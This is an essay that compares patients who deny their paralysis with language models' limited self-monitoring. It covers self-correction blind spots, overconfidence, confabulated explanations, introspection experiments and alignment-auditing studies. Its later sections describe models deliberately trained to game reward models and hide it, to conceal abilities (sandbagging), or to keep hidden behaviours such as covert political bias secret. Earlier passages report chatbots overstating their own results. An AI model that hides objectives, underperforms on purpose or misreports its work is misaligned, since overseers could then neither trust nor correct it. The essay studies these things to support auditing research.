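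Tsui tested 14 openly available models from 2024 and 2025 on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had actually made. The average blind spot was 64.5%, though the models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own replies and Mistral Small from 4.2%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had an average blind spot of 41.4%.

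A model that corrects an error in someone else's text must know how to correct it. Tsui concluded that models often have this knowledge but fail to use it on their own text. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

The likely cause is the training data. Many models learn to hold a conversation from example replies, and the people who write or select these examples prefer polished ones. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large sets made with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the typical example contained between 30 and 170 such words. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On the school maths problems, the model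 also became somewhat worse at correcting the user's errors, which accounts for some of the change in the score. But it now corrected 36.3% of its own errors, up from 1.9%, so most of the improvement was real. Over 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of correcting itself.

Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models. He averaged the activations at the end of the error when it was the model's own and again when it was the user's, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction in activation space that represents whose turn it is. Shifting Llama's activations towards the "user" side raised its success after its own errors on the school maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A shift of the same size in a random direction did nothing. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction,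 so it must work another way.

However, Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate who made the error from whose turn comes next. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply, so it has a chance to object. When the error is at the end of the model's own reply, the reply already looks finished and the model can just stop. The blind spot may therefore partly reflect how often models volunteer a correction, rather than whether they would find the error if asked. Likewise, a patient who doesn't mention her paralysis is in a different state from one who denies it when a doctor asks.

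The most direct evidence on shared machinery comes from reasoning models, whose blind spot was small and sometimes even negative. Some models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family can run with written-out reasoning on or off, using the same weights. Averaged over the three sets of problems, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. In both cases the same weights produce and check the answer, so sharing them can't be what prevented correction with reasoning off.

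Tsui's main results do not show that shared weights are harmless, because they concern planted errors, which did not come from the tested model's own faults. There is no particular reason why a model should be unable to recognise an error that someone else introduced. In the formula, planting errors makes *s* small from the start.

Tsui did a smaller test with errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these errors to the same models as the user's mistakes, they caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as the minimum share that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even that may be slightly too high, because he selected cases where the model had failed, and a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck. These were small models, and some of the problems came from mathematics olympiads, so many of the errors probably reflect a lack of skill.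 But when the same lack of skill produces a wrong answer and stops the model from recognising it as wrong, it has the effect that *s* describes.

Reasoning doesn't always help with such errors either. Liu and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models stated falsehoods with high confidence and then reinforced them through flawed reflection. Writing "wait" gives a model another chance to use information it has learned, but doesn't correct errors in that information.

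### Judging someone else's paralysis

Neurologists have run similar comparisons with patients. Moro and colleagues found that some unaware patients can correctly judge what another paralysed patient is able to do. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022), a later study from Besharati's group, included an experiment in which unaware patients judged the abilities of someone posing as a patient. They were less accurate than the control group, though this trend did not reach statistical significance. The study's subtitle calls third-person awareness "preserved", which may therefore be too strong, since a small study can easily miss a real impairment.

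Besharati and colleagues had earlier found that these patients had trouble with tasks that require a third-person perspective, and suggested that difficulty leaving the first-person perspective might help explain their unawareness. On this account, a patient could know what a paralysed arm looks like and still be unable to see herself as a doctor sees her. Some bedside tests try to help her do so by having the examiner ask how well he could tie a knot if he were in her present state.

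Another test described by Beccherle and colleagues comes closer to Tsui's design. Patients saw pairs of drawings, each showing a one-handed task, such as combing hair, and a two-handed task, such as folding a sheet of paper. Brain-damaged patients judged the complexity of the actions as well as healthy people did, but 31% of the 73 patients gave distorted answers when judging how hard the actions would be for them now. These patients knew that folding paper takes two hands but didn't apply this to themselves.

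The comparison with language models is imperfect because a patient may use different information to judge herself than to judge others. In Tsui's experiment, the model has the same information about the error in both cases, and only the speaker changes. A patient can see that a man in a wheelchair is paralysed, but when she judges herself, she may be relying on a prediction of her own movement. Her correct judgement of him shows that she understands paralysis in general, but not that her brain has registered her own. The patients in the previous section who denied their paralysis yet reached for the middle of a heavy object are stronger evidence that the brain can register a paralysis the patient denies.

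Even so, both lines of research are evidence against the simple argument that a system will miss its errors because it checks them with the machinery that made them. Some patients and some models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it to themselves. Changing the question or the point of view may help them. If the fault has removed the knowledge, as seems to have happened with most of the errors that Tsui's small models made on their own, rephrasing the question won't restore it.

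### Confidence before and after a task

People usually learn something about their ability by trying a task. A 2025 study by Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues tested whether chatbots do too, according to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University press release. People and chatbots predicted how well they would answer trivia questions, forecast American football games and the Academy Awards, and identify hand-drawn sketches. They then did the task and estimated how well they had done.

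Both the people and the chatbots were overconfident before the task. Afterwards, the people's estimates were more accurate. Cash gives the example of someone who predicts 18 correct answers, gets 15 and then estimates 16. The chatbots did not adjust like this and, if anything, became more overconfident. The most extreme case was Google's Gemini, which predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

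Gemini never admitted failure, unlike most of the unaware patients who tried to put on gloves. It was more like the patients who say they have touched the examiner's hand when their arm has not moved. We would also expect this if *s* were high. A system has to recognise boats to notice that a sketch of a boat is not a shoe, and a system that could recognise them would have given the right answer in the first place.

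That explanation can't account for all the results. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 of the 20 sketches, about as many as people did, so it could recognize sketches. The chatbots were also overconfident about trivia. Oppenheimer concluded that AI "appears not to engage in introspection, at least not skillfully", but added that the researchers still don't know how chatbots estimate their confidence.

Cash and colleagues collected the data over two years, using successive versions of ChatGPT, Bard (which became Gemini), Sonnet and Haiku. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed them, so the results may not apply to current models. The models already differed widely, and Sonnet was less overconfident than the others.

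The measure also covers only part of self-knowledge. Liu and colleagues distinguish calibration (how well confidence matches the real rate of success) from sensitivity (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones). A chatbot that overestimates its total score is badly calibrated, but it could still be less confident about the answers it got wrong. A user could then check the least confident answers first.

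### Explanations made up afterwards

A system that can't observe how it reached an answer may still explain it fluently. The classic example comes from a patient known as P.S., whom Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controls the right hand, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. When he then chose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

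When they asked him why, P.S. answered at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that did most of the talking had not seen the snow, but it had seen his left hand point to a shovel, and it produced a reason that fitted. He was confabulating, not lying, and he showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

Something similar happens in patients with neglect. According to *Visuospatial Neglect*, a review of the condition, patients who miss all the targets on the left side of a page may say that they were tired or that the task was boring. According to the review, such answers accompany unawareness only in some cases, and may come from additional damage to the processes that plan and control behaviour. If so, not noticing a failure and inventing a reason for it are separate problems.

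The comparable case in a language model involves simple addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal processes estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9 to make 15 and carry the 1.

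The model probably learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training rewarded any calculation that gave the right sum, but human explanations of addition describe carrying the 1. Nothing required the model's explanation to match its calculation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn more generally against treating words that a model has learned to produce alongside a process as a report on that process. They draw a parallel with psychological research on people who misdescribe what governs their own behaviour.

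Šekrst and Geld criticize a tool intended to give more trustworthy explanations. One part turns a model's activations into an English description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a licence plate identifies a car without showing where it is going. The tool's developers acknowledge that its descriptions can be confabulations, and Anthropic advises checking them by other methods.

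Unlike a patient excusing a failure, Claude added correctly and was wrong only in explaining how it had reached the sum. Confabulation alone therefore isn't evidence of a flaw. But the same explanation would be just as fluent if the calculation were faulty, and a user who relied on it to find the fault would be inspecting a method the model had never used. Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew that P.S. was wrong about the shovel because they had chosen the pictures themselves.

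## Did AI systems ever have the self-monitoring that patients lose?

Before her stroke, a woman with anosognosia for hemiplegia could tell whether her left arm had moved, and she was right to believe that it worked. A language model that falsely reports having checked its answer may never have had any self-monitoring to lose. If so, its false reports resemble the patient's but have a different cause, and treatments that help her may not help the model.

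### An outdated self-image and a borrowed one

Some patients seem to judge themselves by outdated knowledge of their abilities. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* (Bertrand, Landeira-Fernandez and Mograbi, 2016) reviews studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease predicted how well they and their relatives would do on tests. The patients overestimated themselves but judged their relatives fairly accurately, perhaps because they had stopped updating what they knew about their own abilities. They may have stopped updating what they knew about their relatives too, but this would hardly show, since the relatives' abilities had declined much less. One study tested this by adding a fictional patient with moderate impairment, but the result was inconclusive because both the patients and their healthy spouses overestimated the fictional patient. After doing the tests,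 though, the patients overestimated themselves less, which suggests that some of their monitoring still worked.

A language model can get a false self-image from its training text. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had jotted down words, pictured elephants on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times". It could not read aloud, and it did not write drafts before answering. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was most likely imitating what human writers say about their work.

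Patients make similar claims. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes a patient who says "I just walked to the bathroom myself" but is too tired to show the doctor. The patient used to walk to the bathroom, whereas Gemini has never read anything aloud.

To find out whether a model monitors itself, researchers need to know a fact about its internals that the model can't have learned from its training text.

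### Asking models about their own weights

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, created such a fact by altering the models with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. This in effect rounds the weights, since a 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit weight 256 and a 4-bit weight only 16. Engineers routinely quantize models to save memory and make them cheaper to run.

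The researchers tested four openly available models: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Gemma-3-27B from Google. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. Each model answered three kinds of question about itself: whether it had any internal modification, whether it had quantized weights, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question had 240 versions, with different wordings and orders of the options, so that a habit of picking option A would not look like knowledge.

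The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit ones did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the answers varied widely with the rounding method. Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes to general deterioration, not awareness. A model that performs worse overall may also answer this question differently.

The unaltered 16-bit models give the best evidence of what was lost, because testing them is like testing patients before their strokes. These models couldn't reliably report their own state either, so rounding the weights can't have destroyed that ability. Izawa and colleagues conclude that language models "likely never developed" the monitoring circuits that brain damage disrupts in patients.

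At 8 bits, however, three of the models had almost no deficit to notice. Their average scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard multiple-choice questions, changed by 0.2 points or less. The exception was Gemma, which lost 18.8 points under one rounding method. Some 4-bit models did have a serious deficit. Qwen3-32B lost 43.3 of its 69.1 points under the crudest method.

The questions also differed from a neurologist's. A neurologist asks a patient whether he can lift his arm, not which artery is blocked, which no healthy person could tell by introspection. A test closer to the neurologist's would ask the damaged Qwen3-32B whether it can still solve problems it used to solve.

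Reduced precision is also unlike a misaligned goal, meaning a goal that the developers did not intend. Rounding affects weights throughout the model and serves no purpose that the model might pursue or hide. A model that can't report the rounding may or may not be able to report a goal. Finally, the researchers switched off written-out reasoning, which made a great difference in Tsui's experiments on self-correction. They also tested no model larger than 32 billion weights.

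### A signal that the model does not use

A model that can't report its precision may lack the information, or it may have the information and not use it. To find out which, Izawa and colleagues gave the same prompts to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model and trained a probe to identify the version from its activations. A language model computes its activations in a series of stages called layers. Before the first layer with rounded weights, the probe did no better than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. Immediately after that layer, it was right nearly 100% of the time. Its accuracy stayed near 100% through the middle layers and above 80% in the last third of the model.

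They then looked for the same signal in the models' writing by feeding answers from all three versions into the 16-bit model and training a probe on the resulting activations. This probe was right just under 40% of the time, so quantization leaves almost no trace in the text, although it leaves a clear one in the models' own activations.

The patients who deny their paralysis but reach for the middle of a heavy object acted on what they knew, whereas the probe shows only that someone with labelled examples from all three versions can tell the versions apart. A quantized model has no such examples. It has its current activations and, as far as anyone knows, no record of what they were before quantization.

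The researchers next tried to teach the models to use the signal. Building on an earlier technique, introspection adapters, they trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. They attached the same adapter to all three versions and asked each for its precision using identical prompts, so the only clue to the right answer was in the activations. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and reached 100%, even on wordings new to the adapter. As a control, they attached an adapter to three identical 16-bit copies, and accuracy never rose above chance.

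The adapter learned to read the activations without learning to recognise quantization. The researchers had trained it on models quantized with GPTQ, and it failed on models quantized with other methods, where the 8-bit ones always answered "16-bit". Even changing one GPTQ setting made accuracy drop sharply. Training on two methods instead of one did not solve the problem. After training, even the unaltered 16-bit versions answered yes more often when asked simply whether they had been modified.

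Doctors have a similar worry about patients. Besharati and colleagues cite a suggestion that some patients who seem to recover have only learned the "correct" response from being asked so often. The researchers could check for this in the adapter by changing the rounding method, and they found that it had learned responses to particular patterns.

Izawa and colleagues propose another approach, in which a model memorises what its activations look like when it is unaltered and then reports departures from that pattern. This record of what should be happening would be the model's counterpart to the comparator's prediction. They have not yet tested the approach.

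### Showing patients a video of themselves

Izawa and colleagues also had each model read one of its own answers before they asked it about its state. They took the idea from a treatment for anosognosia in which patients watch themselves on video. The patients sometimes improve dramatically, but the models did not.

The first success was with a 76-year-old woman known as LM, whose case Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues published in 2009 and Besharati and colleagues retell. A stroke had completely paralysed LM's left side, but she said she could walk and clap, and said she remembered washing and dressing herself without help. The researchers filmed her answering questions about her abilities and played her a 90-second clip. She said at once that she hadn't been very realistic, and that the video had changed her mind. A month later she was still aware of the paralysis, though her depression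 score was now above average.

The video's effect has two main explanations. It showed LM to herself from the outside, as a doctor would see her, and some patients judge paralysis better from that perspective. It also showed her the arm when she wasn't trying to move it. On the comparator account, a patient who is only watching has no planned movement to mislead her. On either explanation, LM could still recognise paralysis when she saw it, and the video let her do so without relying on the monitoring that had failed.

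Later cases are more mixed. According to Bertrand and colleagues, Besharati's group repeated the result with two patients, 15 and 89 days after their strokes. In *Knowing and not knowing*, Allum, Whittaker and Green (2025) describe DT, a man in his fifties whose unawareness had persisted after a large haemorrhage. Video sessions had a similarly dramatic effect on him, but the unawareness came back. Allum and colleagues also discuss the emotional side of the treatment, which matters because someone who finally sees that he is paralysed, like the distressed patient in Gainotti's account, has received terrible news.

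All this evidence comes from very few people. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, searched for studies of any treatment published since 2006 and found nine, with 24 patients in total. Five of the studies had a single patient, and none was a randomised trial. Only four patients had video treatment, but Kim and colleagues still consider it promising, along with training in which patients attempt actions, fail and analyse their errors. In one patient, a treatment for neglect improved the neglect but not the anosognosia.

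Many patients regain awareness within weeks without treatment, which makes the results harder to interpret. Spontaneous recovery is unlikely to explain why LM changed her mind within minutes. But it could explain why she was still aware a month later, and DT's relapse suggests that a sudden insight doesn't always last by itself.

The comparison is unfair to language models in one respect. A video of a paralysed arm shows the paralysis, but the probe found almost no sign of the flaw in an 8-bit model's text. Even a model with excellent self-monitoring might therefore learn nothing about its flaw from reading that text.

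Izawa and colleagues tested how much anyone could learn from the text by training 16-bit models to identify the precision of the model that wrote it. Training raised their accuracy from 33% to only about 38% when they were given one text, and to about 60% when they were given three, one from each version. With three texts, they picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time. They could recognise severe damage, but only when they had undamaged text to compare it with. In the self-report test, each model was given one answer and nothing to compare it with.

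A better equivalent of video replay would use a model with obvious errors, such as the 4-bit Qwen3-32B that lost most of its score. The researcher would show it its own wrong answers, perhaps presented as another system's, and then ask how well it would do on similar questions. Until someone runs that experiment, the models' failure to improve is weak evidence that they differ from patients.

### Planting a thought in a model

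Better evidence on whether models can monitor themselves comes from experiments that change a model's activations but not its weights. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method called concept injection on models made by Anthropic, his employer. In one example, he recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt, leaving a difference that represents something like "all caps". He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into its activations, added this difference to them and asked whether it noticed anything.

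The model wrote that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before it had written anything about loudness, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own reply. When Lindsey didn't inject a thought, the model wrote that it didn't detect one.

This was one of the successes. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models Lindsey tested, identified injected concepts about 20% of the time, and only when he chose the right layer and strength. He calls the ability "highly unreliable". Even in this successful trial, the model added that the thought was overly intense and stood out unnaturally, which Lindsey suspects was embellishment. A single self-report can therefore contain both a real observation and a confabulation.

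Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence is internal and does not pass through text that the model has already written.
- The model represents the fact that it is in this state before reporting it, and does not merely blurt out a word that the state makes likely.

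Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud fails the first condition. The injection experiments are good evidence for the first three conditions, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. Asking the model whether it notices an unusual thought helps with the fourth, because a stronger tendency to say "shouting" would not by itself make the model answer "yes".

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the comparator. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. On its next turn, the model described the word as an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that point, the model treated the word as intentional. It was apparently comparing what it had said with some trace of what it had been about to say, and the injection had falsified that trace. According to the comparator account, patients go wrong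 by relying on the plan in a similar way.

The models Tsui tested often failed to correct errors planted in their own replies, but the test required them to object without being asked. Lindsey's experiment suggests that some models can tell a planted word from one they intended if the conversation gives them a reason to.

The most sensitive layer for this task was earlier than the one for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms. If so, a model may be able to monitor one thing but not another, much as a patient may know about her poor memory but not about her paralysis.

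### How a planted thought becomes a report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind such reports in three smaller, openly available models. Each prompt contained ten labelled words or parts of words. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none, without changing the text, and the model had to give the label or answer "none". They scored the first thing the model would write, so it had no earlier output of its own to use as evidence.

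Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. On average, Llama-3.1-8B found the right position in 44% of trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%. These figures overstate how well the models do in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The models also gave false alarms. With one set of labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection. Still, the models could not find the position when the researchers injected random changes of the same size, so they were not just reacting to a large disturbance.

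Zou and colleagues traced the reports to attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In the middle layers, a group of 32 "gate heads", about 3% or 4% of the heads in each model, influenced whether the model reported a position at all. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" helped determine which position it named. When the researchers set the gate heads to their normal values during an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the position.

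In that condition, the model has information about the disturbance but doesn't report it. This resembles the explanation of anosognosia as a disconnection between parts of the brain. Because the researchers switched off a pathway that had been working, the experiment shows that a model can lose some self-monitoring it once had.

Llama-3.1-8B, which was tested in both this study and the one on quantization, could often locate an injected concept but couldn't report that its weights had been rounded. A likely reason is that an injection changes the activations at one position and leaves the others for comparison, whereas quantization affects every position. The model may be able to detect differences within a text but not a condition that is always present. No one has tested this explanation directly.

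### Does detecting a disturbance count as introspection?

Sceptics say such results don't show that models have special access to their own states. According to Izawa and colleagues, Siyuan Song and colleagues found in 2025 that openly available models had no privileged self-access, meaning they knew nothing about themselves that an outsider with the same evidence wouldn't know.

They also credit Song and colleagues with testing whether models can estimate their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model's estimate changed with the wording of the question and was no better than its estimate of another model's temperature. This counts against an example that Comșa and Shanahan consider a minimal form of introspection. Comșa and Shanahan set Gemini 1.0 Pro to a low temperature, and it correctly inferred the setting from how consistent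 its recent answers had been. But anyone could draw that inference from the text, so the example fails Lindsey's third condition. When asked the same question at a high temperature, the model gave a rambling reply with no accurate estimate.

The evidence on privileged access is divided. Zou and colleagues cite work by Felix Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than an equally trained observer could. They also summarise two criticisms of concept injection, including one from Ely Hahami and colleagues, who found that an injection can make a model more likely to say yes to any question. This bias partly explains why models succeed when asked whether something has changed, but it can't explain how a model picks the right position out of ten. Results from harder versions of Hahami's own test also held up against the objection.

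In the other criticism, Shashwat Singh and colleagues argue that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual, without representing it as a state of their own. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspective if the model's report of it meets Lindsey's conditions. The dispute matters less for the comparison with patients, because a comparator only has to signal a mismatch, whether or not philosophers would call the signal introspection.

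An anomaly detector responds to departures from what is normal. A patient's paralysis is a departure from decades of normal movement, but if training leaves a model misreading double negatives, the misreading is normal for that model. The model could pass all of Lindsey's tests and still detect nothing unusual when it misreads a double negative in a contract.

### What "never had it" can mean

Lindsey's and Zou's experiments are strong evidence that language models have some self-monitoring, though it is unreliable. Models in these experiments located injected concepts at several times the rate of chance and distinguished planted words from intended ones, neither of which would be possible without some self-monitoring.

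The claim is more plausible for particular facts about a model, such as the precision of its weights. Ordinary training does little to teach a model to report its precision, since knowing it doesn't help predict the next word. The adapter's rapid success suggests that the missing step was small, but its failure on other rounding methods shows how easily training can teach the right answers without the general ability. Healthy people have similar gaps, since they can feel where their arms are but not which parts of their brains produce that feeling.

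Patients and AI systems can also differ in whether their self-image was ever accurate. LM believed she could walk because she had walked for most of her life, and a video was enough to update that belief. Gemini's description of itself as a poet reading aloud was never true, so there is no earlier, accurate version to restore. Correcting it would mean replacing a description learned from human writers with one that depends on the model's actual states.

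Some models may nevertheless be closer to patients in this respect. Lindsey found that certain older Claude models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, while variants of the same models did better after training that discouraged refusals. Both versions came from the same initial training, so the reluctant ones probably had some of the ability but did not show it, which is more like suppression than loss. A clearer equivalent of a stroke would be a model that passed these tests, then failed them after further training even when it did not refuse to answer.

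## What does access to an AI system's internals reveal that a brain scan cannot?

A scan after a stroke shows which tissue has died, and a functional scan, which tracks blood flow, shows roughly which regions are active. Neither shows what the tissue computes. The researchers who mapped cut connections in anosognosia had to estimate them from the brains of healthy people. The developers of a language model don't have to estimate connections, because they have every weight on file and can record every activation. They can also change a single weight or activation and run the same prompt again to see what difference it makes.

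Neurologists can intervene in a brain only crudely, for instance by disturbing a patch of cortex with magnetic pulses. They can't reconnect one bundle of fibres in a patient who denies her paralysis and then ask her again about her arm. Developers can try the equivalent on a model. Zou and colleagues did the reverse of reconnecting. They held a model's gate heads at their normal values, and the model mostly stopped reporting injected concepts. The hard part is finding which of a model's several billion numbers matter, since none is labelled.

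### Reading, changing and comparing activations

Suppose developers suspect that their translation model misreads double negatives. They could start with a probe. They collect clauses whose meaning they know, record the model's activations on each one, and train a classifier that multiplies every activation by a learned number and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The *h* values are the activations, and training sets the *w* values and *b* so that the score is positive when a clause permits something and negative when it forbids something. If the probe then classifies new double negatives correctly while the model mistranslates them, the correct reading is somewhere in the model. If the probe fails, the model may lack the correct reading or have it in a form that such a simple sum can't detect.

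A probe detects only the property its makers trained it to detect, and they need examples where that property is already known. Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built a more flexible tool in *LatentQA* (2024), point out that ordinary probes give only a number or a single word. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Probes could read a model's numerical precision almost perfectly, even though the model itself could not report it.

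To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. Šekrst and Geld take their standard for this from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A component associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas component had been only a by-product, replacing it would not have changed the answer.

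Even this test could mislead, because Lindsey's group found the components in a simplified model trained to imitate the real one, and the simplified model might work differently inside. But they measured the effect of the swap on the real model's answer, so predictions from a misleading imitation would tend to fail. A stroke also intervenes in the brain, but nobody chooses which part it damages.

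Developers can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself by giving both versions the same text and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Few stroke patients had a brain scan shortly before their stroke, let alone one taken during the same task, such as trying to raise an arm. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Julian Minder and colleagues had an AI agent study such differences, and that it inferred the subject of a model's extra training significantly more accurately than methods that only questioned the model. That training was narrow, though, and narrow training changes a small and readable part of the activations. A flaw that built up over the whole of training might not leave such a clear trace.

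The comparison is also harder when investigators don't know what kind of difference to expect. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams. One team trains two similar models, one of them on data that includes a hidden harmful behaviour. The other team must identify the compromised model with little or no information about the harm, although the two models perform almost identically on harmless data.

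### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known test of this kind is a blind game that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Chatbots are commonly trained using a reward model, a second program that scores their answers in place of human judges. A chatbot can score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. For the game, Marks and colleagues trained a chatbot to do this and to hide it.

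*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of the model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained. The model first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were not, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor. A second stage of training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

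An auditor who notices the chocolate has found only a symptom and must still discover what connects it to the dozens of other oddities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference, but later experiments with AI auditors provide better evidence.

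In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same challenge to an AI agent. The agent could talk to the model, search data and use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a few components from a learned dictionary. Many of these components match recognisable topics. In one example, the agent suspected from the components that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing it in conversation.

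According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The tool may therefore have worked partly as a search engine for incriminating documents. Access to training data still gives investigators an advantage over neurologists, who have no transcript of everything that shaped a patient's brain. But investigators benefit only if they search the data well. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with new agents, those with only the first-stage data did better than those with all of it. The agents with all the data seemed to assume that the fault came from the later training, and mostly searched the data from that training.

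The model in this game is more like the deceptive translator from the contract example than like a patient, so a method that uncovers what that model withholds may still find nothing in a model with a self-concealing flaw.

### Training models to report what they have learned

Researchers can try to repair a model's self-report instead of reading its activations from outside. Izawa and colleagues tried this in their precision experiments, using a technique that *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had applied to learned behaviours.

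1. The researchers take one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and train many copies of it, each with a behaviour that they have chosen. One copy adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling, and another plays down fire risks.
2. For each copy, they write answers to general questions such as whether it has any unusual habits. The answers describe that copy's behaviour in the first person.
3. They attach the same small adapter to all the copies and train only the adapter, until each copy gives its own description.
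4. They try the adapter on copies they had held back, score the reports for accuracy, and train the adapter further to favour accurate reports over invented ones.
5. They attach the finished adapter to models it has never met.

Let *M* be the original weights, Δᵢ the change that gave copy *i* its behaviour, and *A* the adapter. Step 3 adjusts only *A*, so that for every *i*, a model with weights *M* + Δᵢ + *A* is as likely as possible to give the right description. Because every copy gets the same *A* and the questions are general, the adapter can't succeed by memorising one answer, and the differences between the reports have to come from the copies.

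The main test used AuditBench, the collection of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questions a model, with or without an extra tool, and submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right.

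Shenoy and colleagues report that investigators with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the best other tool and 44% for the best one that reads or alters activations. The adapter's lead over the best other tool may be smaller, because a later edition of AuditBench puts that tool at 58.0%. That tool gives the model many unfinished texts and collects the continuations, without accessing the model's internals. Investigators who could only chat with the models succeeded 35.5% of the time.

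In Sheshadri's experiments, access to a model's internals did not reliably help investigators find its flaws. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models most effectively trained not to confess. When one tool pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty, the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. The models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigators followed these false leads.

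The adapter has a similar problem, because it often causes models to report behaviours from its training that they do not have. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that conceal some of their abilities. With the adapter attached, these two models claimed to be concealing abilities in 33.0% of their responses, while AuditBench models that were not concealing abilities made the same claim in 15.8%. The difference is useful to someone who can compare both groups, but a single report from one model is much weaker evidence.

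Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the hidden-objective model. The replica's self-reports covered 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter, and the 16 included one that its makers had never directly trained into it. But the reports never included its objective of getting high scores from reward models. This is like a patient who can list her falls, dropped cups and unbuttoned sleeves but not say that her arm is paralysed.

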